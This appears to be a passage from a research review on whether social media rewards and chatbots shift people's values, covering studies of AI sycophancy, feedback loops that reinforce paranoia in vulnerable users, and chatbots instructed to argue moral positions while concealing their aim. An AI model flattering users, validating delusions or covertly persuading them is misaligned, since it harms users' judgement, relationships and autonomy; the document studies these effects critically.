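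Other research supports the idea that people learn from rewards on social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that learning models first developed to explain animal behaviour could account for people's posting in four large online datasets. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting again.

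These studies measured posts, and people can post outrage that they don't feel. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* asked people how angry, disgusted and repulsed they felt. The same person reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when using Twitter than at other times, though people may also open Twitter because something has already made them angry. Outrage is also a passing emotion, and it can recur without a change in values. Someone can be outraged every evening for a month because the news keeps offending the values she already had.

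Likes also show people that others agree with them. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests how this agreement could spread outrage. A few people might condemn someone online, others might see it and join in, and the group would become more visible and influential as it grew. This may help explain online shaming.

In this research, the rewards came from other users' ordinary reactions. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, warned in 2018 that a company or government could choose the rewards deliberately. In *What worries me about AI*, he argued that platforms hold enough data to build very accurate psychological profiles of their users. In a thread that Olia Lialina (2018) reposted to a mailing list, he described a loop in which an operator observes people's opinions and keeps adjusting what they see until they hold the opinions the operator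 wants.

Chollet listed several ways a feed could steer users towards views its operator favours. In positive social reinforcement, when a user posts a favoured view, the feed shows the post mainly to people who will like it. Negative social reinforcement means showing an unwelcome post mainly to people who will attack it. In identity reinforcement, the feed pairs the favoured view with signs of a group the user belongs to or would like to join. Chollet noted that advertisers had long used some of these methods, including identity reinforcement, but only weakly and without targeting individuals.

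Chollet argued that this would be possible but offered no experiment in support. The argument is important because the operator would only have to choose the audience, without writing anything persuasive. Whether anyone has a reason to do this is a separate question. The method would fail if approval and attacks changed only what people say in public.

### Does approval change private opinions?

In *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) tested predictions from social feedback theory, which holds that people gradually adopt as their own the opinions that others reward. In an anonymous online survey, participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. Some of them then came to a laboratory in Leipzig, gave their opinion again, and received two comments on it, presented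 as coming from other participants. The researchers had written the comments, and a computer assigned them at random. Up to two weeks later, everyone rated the statement again in private.

People did not become more extreme after receiving two supportive comments, which is evidence against the idea that approval strengthens opinions. Among those who had agreed with the statement at first, agreement fell by about 10 points after two supportive comments and by about 7 points in the comparison group, which received no comments. People who had disagreed at first moved towards the middle with or without support. The largest average change was a drop of about 6 points in agreement, in the group that received one supportive comment and one critical one. Sarközi and colleagues had expected those two comments to cancel out.

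This result weakens the case for social feedback theory, but it isn't decisive. Only 37 people received purely supportive comments, and only once, from strangers. A regular user of social media gets far more feedback, much of it from friends. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people come to believe whatever others reward them for saying.

Step 4 suggests another way approval could work. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. In one of his examples, a man asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he must, since he's always eating it. On this theory, likes affect the woman's values indirectly, by changing what she writes, which she then treats as evidence of what she cares about.

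Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been enjoyable. Students who received one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received twenty. Festinger thought the students were reducing the discomfort of having said something they didn't believe. Bem thought that twenty dollars gave students an obvious explanation for what they had said, while one dollar left them to conclude that they had meant it. A like is a small reward, closer to one dollar than to twenty. If the woman realises how much likes have influenced her, she can discount her posts as evidence of her views, but otherwise she may take them as sincere.

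Bem expected people to rely on their own behaviour to judge an attitude mainly when their inner sense of it is weak or unclear. Likes should therefore have a limited effect on a person's most important values, which people usually know well. They could have more effect on values people have seldom thought about, which also tend to be less stable in the Australian survey by Lake and colleagues.

The best evidence that people can persuade themselves to adopt a value comes from a study by Arieli and colleagues, in which students' higher ratings of benevolence lasted four weeks. But the session combined reflection on their own conduct with evidence about human kindness, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from observing themselves. The study also didn't reward students for making one kind of statement over another.

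### How chatbots come to approve of their users

Chatbots often approve of a thought while the user is still forming it, whereas a like on social media usually arrives after a post is finished. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to give an affirming response whether the user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

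This sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers first train a model to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score samples of the model's responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that people tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, so their scores reward agreement as well as accuracy, and the model learns to agree. Selective reinforcement therefore shapes the model, and the model's agreement then rewards its users.

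People's ratings favour agreement, at least in conversations about opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. A chatbot with no special instructions scored about as well as the sycophantic ones. Developers also collect approval ratings from real chats. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues object that this approach assumes that what users like in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later.

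### What a sycophantic chatbot does to its users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied conflicts between people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models approved of the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

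The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot approved of what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. Afterwards, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human didn't weaken the effects.

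Some or all of this half-point difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, rather than from approval making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second model to remove approving language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that disapproval accounts for a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams didn't measure quite the same things. A friend's advice to apologise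 may help more than a chatbot's flattery harms, but someone who asks the chatbot instead of the friend misses that advice.

Both teams measured people's responses to particular conflicts. Someone who feels they were right to shout at their sister is making a moral judgment about one act. They might now give benevolence a lower priority, or they might just have come to believe that she started it.

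*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, looks at political attitudes instead. It was posted as a preprint in September 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues still cited it as one in May 2026. According to its abstract, the three experiments involved 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with a chatbot. Some discussed gun control with one that agreed with them, challenged them, or had no special instructions, while others discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment added abortion, immigration and health care as topics.

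Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the agreeable chatbots. They saw those chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to discount the agreement.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most useful for judging selective reinforcement because it separated validation from information. Some agreeable chatbots gave facts that supported the user's side, and others offered only validation. Attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If approval worked as the learning rule predicts, validation alone should have strengthened the attitudes. Together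 with the Leipzig result, this suggests that approval by itself doesn't change people's opinions much, at least in one session. Approval may matter more because people enjoy it and return to the chatbot, where they hear more one-sided facts.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested repeated use. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans were assigned to have 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. They didn't start to rate themselves more highly compared with the average person, and their intellectual humility didn't change.

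Their view of other people did change a little. They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot leads people to judge their friends by a higher standard. These results show a change in where people prefer to get advice, and perhaps in what they expect of friendship, but they don't show that people valued their friends less.

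A sycophantic chatbot can still move people away from the choice they were leaning towards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. The chatbot flattered people and offered more considerations on the side they already favoured, but its advice on average moved them away from their first inclination. Most of the experts surveyed had failed to predict this. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. This effect weakened when they made the chatbot more sycophantic.

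This result is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding about facts. In both cases, the information people received mattered most, and the result depended on how one-sided that information was. A chatbot that presents only the user's side can make her views more extreme even without compliments, but flattery may be fairly harmless if the chatbot also mentions the other side.

### Feedback loops with vulnerable users

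Averages could hide large effects on a few people. Dohnány and colleagues, some of whom are psychiatrists, describe a loop in which a user expresses a worry, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at UK clinics.

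The loop is probably most dangerous for people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and for isolated people. Isolated users may talk with the chatbot longer and have nobody else to question what it tells them.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having one copy of a language model play a user and another play a chatbot. Each simulated user began by wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left him out of a lunch. In 300 such conversations, the more paranoid either side's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The test shows that paranoia can escalate in text between two copies of a model, but because no real person took part, it doesn't show how often real users would become more paranoid in the same way.

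In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey report *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 44.5% of respondents said AI made them more certain of their important beliefs, and 38.5% said this of social media. People who scored higher on a measure of delusional thinking were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37), and more likely to hide how much they used it. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether chatbots made anyone more delusional or whether people already prone to delusional thinking seek out chatbots.

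A loop like this might not require faulty reasoning. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports that a team led by Kartik Chandra at MIT has proved mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a delusion.

Delusions are beliefs, though, and beliefs can change while values stay the same. The same kind of loop could change a user's values if he kept telling a chatbot what matters most to him and it kept agreeing, but Dohnány and colleagues didn't test that.

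### Does reinforcement only strengthen what is already there?

A defender of the amplification view could accept all of this and still argue that reinforcement only amplifies attitudes a person already has. A feed can only reward indignation that someone has expressed, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with views its user already holds.

The problem with this argument is that people's values compete, so strengthening an existing value can change their priorities. Suppose the woman whose company has offered her a job in another city rates care for those close to her at 4.8 out of 6 and achievement at 4.6. If months of encouragement raise achievement to 5.0, she has acquired no new value and cares about those close to her as much as before. But achievement now ranks above care, and she may take the job when before she would have stayed.

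But this only happens if one kind of thought gets more approval than another, so sycophancy alone isn't enough. A chatbot that praised her ambition and her loyalty equally would leave the balance between them unchanged. In the learning model, if indignant and fair-minded posts both earned 0.6, both expectations would rise to 0.53 and the share of indignant posts would stay at 50%.

If a chatbot mirrors its users, ambitious people will mostly hear praise for ambition and loyal people praise for loyalty, which would amplify the values they already hold. But if it rewards the same kind of thought in everyone, it would shift values across the population.

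There are hints that chatbots do the second as well as the first. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. Most people who ask for advice describe a problem from their own side, so a chatbot that sides with the user will tend to favour the user's interests over those of the people they describe. If that affected values at all, it would probably favour self-enhancement over benevolence, whatever the user's politics.

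Nobody has shown that rewarding some thoughts and feelings changes what a person values. Ibrahim and colleagues had much of what a test would need, including random assignment, a neutral comparison and three weeks of repeated conversations, but their main outcomes didn't include a ranking of personal values. A full test would add that ranking, reward one kind of statement more than another, record what people said over the weeks, and continue after the rewards stopped.

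## Can a chatbot that argues for a moral position change a person's morals?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions on British policies 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But an opinion on a policy is only an attitude, and changing it doesn't necessarily change a person's morals.

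Two papers from April 2026 describe experiments in which chatbots argued directly about right and wrong. The researchers chose which side the chatbot argued for, so if people came to agree with that side, the chatbot did more than amplify what they already thought.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

For one of the papers, researchers built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They gave the first deontological (rule-based) principles, which hold that some acts, such as killing, are wrong even when they lead to a better result. They gave the second utilitarian (consequence-based) principles, which hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

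In the first experiment, people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. People discussed each dilemma with the chatbot and then decided whether the act in the dilemma was appropriate. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 dropped out and the researchers excluded two more, leaving 124.

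*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives an example of this type of dilemma. A mother carrying a child falls into the road in front of a car that can't stop in time. The driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Someone who follows a rule against harming people won't swerve, while someone who weighs the outcomes will, because one person gets hurt instead of two. In a second version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was. Swerving now breaks the rule and also makes the outcome worse, so neither person would swerve. Psychologists call the first version incongruent and the second congruent, and the experiment used ten dilemmas of each kind.

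The congruent dilemmas help show why a person accepts harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) points out that people with many psychopathic traits are more willing than others to kill one person to save several. This is probably because they mind causing harm less, not because they care more about the general good. Both explanations fit their answers to incongruent dilemmas. Their answers to congruent dilemmas can distinguish the two, because someone who cares about outcomes will refuse to do harm that makes things worse.

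### How process dissociation works

The GPT-4o study used process dissociation, which calculates two scores from a person's answers. U measures the inclination to choose the best outcome, and D measures the inclination to reject harm whatever the outcome.

The method assumes that a person's concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − U, her aversion to harm leads her to reject the act with probability D. If neither operates, she accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, both inclinations lead her to reject the act, so the probability that she rejects it is U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent dilemma, concern for outcomes leads her to accept the act, so the probability that she rejects it is only (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, and D follows from that:

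U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in 9 of the 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of the 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. A man also rejects the harmful act in 5 of the incongruent dilemmas, but in only 6 of the congruent ones. His U is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and his D is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. Counting only the incongruent answers would give them the same score, even though the man is less sensitive to both outcomes and harm.

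D cannot be calculated for someone who rejects every congruent act and accepts every incongruent one, because her U would be 1 and the formula would require dividing by zero. The researchers had to drop one such person from the first experiment and four from the second.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that U mainly reflects a wish to maximise overall benefit, but that D can reflect either an emotional aversion to harmful acts or deliberate use of a moral rule. A chatbot could presumably raise D by increasing either one.

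### What happened to people's scores

The researchers published standardised scores, in which 0 is the average across the whole experiment and 1 is one standard deviation above it. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* standardises process dissociation scores in a similar way.

| Group and score | Before | Right after the chats | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot: D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
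| Rule-based chatbot: U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based chatbot: D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based chatbot: U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two groups had nearly equal scores before the chats. Right after the chats, they differed by d = 0.90 on D and d = 0.98 on U, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. People who talked with the rule-based chatbot kept about 70% of their rise in D, and people who talked with the consequence-based one kept about 80% of their rise in U.

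The researchers assigned people at random, so the gap between the groups is good evidence that the chatbots' principles made a difference. But every group had a chatbot, so it's harder to tell how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that reflection alone can make people more attentive to moral rules, so some of the rise in D might have come simply from discussing the dilemmas. People in the consequence-based group discussed the same 20 dilemmas and their D didn't rise, which counts against this explanation, though their chatbot's arguments could have cancelled out the effect of reflection.

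The second experiment, with 274 Americans, did have a comparison group that judged the dilemmas alone. Both chatbots moved people in the intended direction. Relative to the comparison group, the rule-based chatbot raised D by d = 0.77 and lowered U by about as much. The consequence-based chatbot raised U by d = 0.67 and left D about the same.

Other research suggests that moral arguments based on rules persuade people more easily than those based on consequences. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine dilemmas about whether to sacrifice a person to save others. Rule-based advice reliably changed their choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no clear difference. People in the GPT-4o experiments could reply to the chatbot, which may be why consequence-based arguments worked better there.

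### From dilemmas to politics

The second experiment also tested whether the change spread to issues the chatbots hadn't discussed. After the dilemmas, people imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the change in D. The rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.63 points compared with the group that had no chatbot. Among people in the same group, each extra point of D was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement with a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of about −0.5.

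Through D, the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The effects on agreement ranged from about a fifth to half of a point:

- Freedom of choice on abortion: −0.52
- Mandatory vaccination: −0.44
- Compulsory organ donation after death: −0.43
- The use of any method, including torture, to interrogate terrorists: −0.31
- Government surveillance of communications and public spaces: −0.29
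- A ban on most private gun ownership: −0.22

The death penalty was the exception on agreement, but people's willingness to vote for it still fell.

A conversation that never mentioned politics seems to have reduced people's support for policies from both sides. Abortion rights and gun restrictions are mostly causes of the American left, while the death penalty and harsh interrogation have more support on the right. This doesn't look like partisan amplification, which would have increased each side's support for its own policies. Because a conversation can apparently have this effect without mentioning politics, it matters who chooses a model's principles.

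However, these indirect effects don't show that support fell overall. If the chatbot lowered support for a policy by 0.5 points through D but raised it by 0.4 in some other way, support would fall by only 0.1 points. The link between D and policy support is also just a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but couldn't randomly assign D. People with a high D may dislike new policies for some other reason.

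The consequence-based chatbot clearly raised U, but it had no significant indirect effect on opinions on any policy. The researchers had expected this. Two people who both care about outcomes can still disagree about whether a gun ban would save lives, so making both of them care more won't necessarily move their opinions in the same direction.

### A principle, or a preference for doing nothing?

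The policy results are harder to interpret because, as Gawronski and Ng point out, following the rule means doing nothing in most dilemmas of this kind. A high D could therefore reflect either respect for the rule or a general preference for inaction. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, notes that some people may simply not want to interfere in events.

To distinguish a duty to protect someone from a preference for inaction, Gawronski and Ng describe a variation on a well-known dilemma in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In the variation, the man is already falling, and grabbing his arm would save him but let the trolley kill the five. Someone who believes they have a duty to protect the man would not push him in the first case and would grab his arm in the second, while someone who just prefers inaction would do nothing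 in either.

All 11 policies in the GPT-4o experiment were new, so rejecting them meant leaving things as they were. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot became less supportive of nearly all of them, as you'd expect if they had come to prefer inaction. If they had learned to take moral rules more seriously, they might instead have judged the policies case by case, since it's easier to find a rule against torture than a rule against quarantine. The researchers had predicted something similar to a preference for inaction. They expected these people to worry about taking part in something wrong, and so to favour existing policies.

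If this is right, the chatbot's influence did spread beyond the dilemmas, but it may have changed people's caution more than their moral principles. Preferences for inaction also seem easier to shift. Gawronski and Ng report a study that measured people twice, one month apart. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.84 for sensitivity to moral norms and 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences, but only 0.41 for preferring inaction, partly because that measure was noisier. Researchers could test whether caution explains the chatbot's effect by asking people about proposals to repeal existing policies, or by using dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action.

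### Five minutes of argument in Hong Kong

In the other paper, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot argued about everyday misconduct. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, mostly students in their early twenties. Participants read about eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each event was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved.

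After rating an event, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. They spoke aloud in Chinese, and the chatbot replied in text. For four of the events, the chatbot tried to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the event above 5, for instance by mentioning the pressures the person in the event was under, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5, for instance by mentioning harm that person could have foreseen. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot not to reveal what it was doing. For the other four events, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated all eight events a third time about two weeks later.

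Everyone who returned had rated at least one event above 5 that the chatbot then discussed, but only 26 of them had both kinds of persuasion. Their average ratings were:

| What the chatbot did | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

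According to the abstract, effect sizes ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversations and from 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later. These would be very large effects, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence grew over time.

The printed effect sizes appear to be a mistake. When the same people give two ratings, researchers often calculate the effect size, d, by dividing the average change by the spread of the individual changes. The printed figures seem to be the spread itself. Ratings in the stricter condition rose by an average of 1.25, and dividing this by the printed 1.58 gives an effect size of 0.79. Unlike 1.58, this fits the paper's significance tests. With this correction, the effect for stricter views was 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later. For leniency, it was 0.54 and then 0.51. These are medium to large effects, but they didn't grow, and the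 paper's tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

The effects are smaller when the persuasive conversations are compared with the unrelated ones. Teng and colleagues made this comparison using a "persuasion index", which is the change in a rating divided by the first rating, with changes in the direction the chatbot argued for counted as positive. The average index was higher for the persuasive conversations by about 0.11 at first and 0.13 two weeks later. The test statistics imply effect sizes of about 0.49 at first, which is at most medium, and 0.31 after two weeks, which is small to medium.

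### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Even this comparison may overstate the chatbot's effect. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so a rating that drifted back towards the middle by itself would count as a success. This drift, called regression to the mean, is probably why the Army officers' ratings rose with or without a letter.

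The index doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a man rates one event 8 because he is in a bad mood and another 3 because he misreads it. The next time, he rates them 7 and 4, without any influence from a chatbot. If these were events from the persuasive conversations, both changes would count as positive, and the index would be 1/8 = 0.13 and 1/3 = 0.33, an average of 0.23. If they were comparison events, the fall from 8 to 7 would count as negative, and the average would be only 0.10. This difference would make it seem that the persuasive chatbot had worked.

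To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues divided the comparison events into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. They then compared each set with the persuasion events that started on the same side of 5. Only the events that the chatbot had argued about changed significantly between the first and second ratings. This is good evidence that the immediate change wasn't regression to the mean.

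The check is much less convincing for the two-week result. Between the second and third ratings, ratings of the comparison events that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the events that the chatbot had argued to excuse stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups of events narrowed. Someone's rating might drop from 7.5 to 7 because of the chatbot and stay there, but if it would have drifted down to 7 within two weeks anyway, the chatbot has made no lasting difference. Teng and colleagues don't report the comparison that would test this, which is whether ratings changed more from first to last for the excused events than for comparison events that started at the same level.

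Another possible explanation applies to the immediate result too. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and perhaps thinking about almost any event for five minutes would make people more moderate. A man who first gives the teacher an 8 might remember a strict teacher he liked, while a man who gives her a 2 might imagine his own child in the class. The comparison chats were about unrelated topics, so nobody spent five minutes thinking about an event without a chatbot trying to persuade them. A neutral discussion of the same events would have tested this explanation. So would choosing the chatbot's side at random, as in the GPT-4o study, because half of the arguments would then have pushed people further from the middle.

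The choice of events may also have made persuasion easier. Teng and colleagues used a pilot survey to pick events that people found moderately immoral and judged with only moderate confidence, which left room for ratings to move in both directions. Because people held these views loosely, the results provide little evidence about whether five minutes with a chatbot could change a conviction someone has held for years.

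### Persuaded by reasons, or just following advice?

When a person accepts a chatbot's verdict, she may have adopted the principle behind it, or she may just have trusted the chatbot. There is reason to expect her to judge other cases differently only if she adopted the principle.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these possibilities using ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in Britain gave their opinion on a dilemma, asked a chatbot for advice on other matters, and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. For one group, the recommendation came with sensible reasons, such as the useful things the extra $100 could buy. For another, it just restated the facts. For a third, it came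 with absurd reasons, including a prophecy by fortune-telling squirrels.

On a 100-point scale, people who read the sensible reasons or no reasons moved an average of 8 points towards the selfish option, with no significant difference between the two groups. People who read the absurd reasons moved 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with moral advice if it seems good enough, without being persuaded by the arguments. An earlier experiment with 490 people supports this. Some participants first saw the chatbot give ridiculous advice, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to fix a struggling group project. They rated it as much less trustworthy, but its moral advice swayed them as much as it swayed people who had seen it give good advice.

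Reasons seem to matter more in longer arguments about policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the conditions with more claims were more persuasive. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so people may not closely examine the information that persuades them.

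In both April experiments, people judged a case moments after hearing arguments about it, so some of the immediate change could be the kind of deference Landes and colleagues found. The policy results are harder to explain this way, because the chatbot hadn't recommended anything about vaccination or guns.

### Have these people's values changed?

Neither April paper measured values with a questionnaire such as Schwartz's. Despite their paper's title, Teng and colleagues measured moral judgments, since each rating is a verdict on a particular act. The GPT-4o experiments came closer to measuring values, because a person's D and U scores summarise 20 verdicts and describe how much weight she tends to give to avoiding harm and to outcomes, which is more like a general principle. Both papers can still be assessed on the four tests of value change: whether people were only supplying the expected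 answer, whether their behaviour changed, whether the change lasted, and whether it spread to other issues.

In both experiments, people judged a case, heard a chatbot argue about it and then judged it again, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers wanted. Teng and colleagues excluded psychology students and used an experimenter who couldn't understand the conversations, which should have reduced the pressure to please. They also report that participants were unaware of the influence, but they infer this from participants finding the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other one. Someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing with them. The policy questions in the second GPT-4o experiment are less open to the guessing problem, because few people would guess that a discussion of rules and harm was meant to put them off organ donation.

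Neither paper measured behaviour, though people did say how willing they were to vote for imaginary policies. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by letting people give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. But the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so people may have given more because they had learned that giving works, without caring more about children. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

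The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger for the GPT-4o experiment than for the Hong Kong one, because the GPT-4o groups started at the same level and regression to the mean should have affected them equally. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers or the chatbot's arguments. Two weeks is also a short follow-up. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Moral inclinations could last longer than opinions, but neither April experiment followed people long enough to show this.

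The evidence that the changes spread is mixed. In Hong Kong, the chatbot argued about how immoral the events were but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people wanted. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate judgment, which is fair, but if people had adopted a stricter or more lenient outlook, it should have affected both judgments somewhat. They also didn't ask about any new events. The policy results are the best sign that a chatbot changed something broader than a set of verdicts, although only one of the two chatbots produced them, and the researchers measured them in the same session as the conversations. The people who came back after two weeks had taken part in the other experiment, which didn't cover policies, so nobody knows whether the wariness about new laws lasted even that long.

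## Can AI shift values without arguing for anything?

The chatbots in the April experiments each argued for a side. People who want help with a decision usually get something milder, such as a chatbot's list of things to consider or software's suggestion for finishing a sentence in an email. The list directs attention to some things over others, and the writer may come to treat the suggested words as her own. Researchers published experiments on both in 2026.

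### Which values come to mind

A person has many values but may have only two or three in mind when she makes a decision. Psychologists call a value activated when something has brought it to mind. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland, and by Lilach Sagiv and others, for the view that values influence a choice when they are activated. They also cite research which found that an idea someone has just used affects how she interprets the next ambiguous thing she meets, and that this effect weakens with time.

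Suppose the woman with the job offer asks a chatbot what to consider. It might give four sentences to her salary and prospects and one to her partner. Every sentence could be true, and the chatbot could leave the choice to her, but she would have her career on her mind when she made it. If activation works as these psychologists think, her priorities should shift quickly and then drift back.

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a test of this with 200 American adults. They had preregistered the study, recording their questions and methods in advance. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and answered a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

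All three dilemmas set someone's own interests against other people's. One was about a job offer like the woman's. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a disabled sibling, but had signed a lease on a home two hours away.

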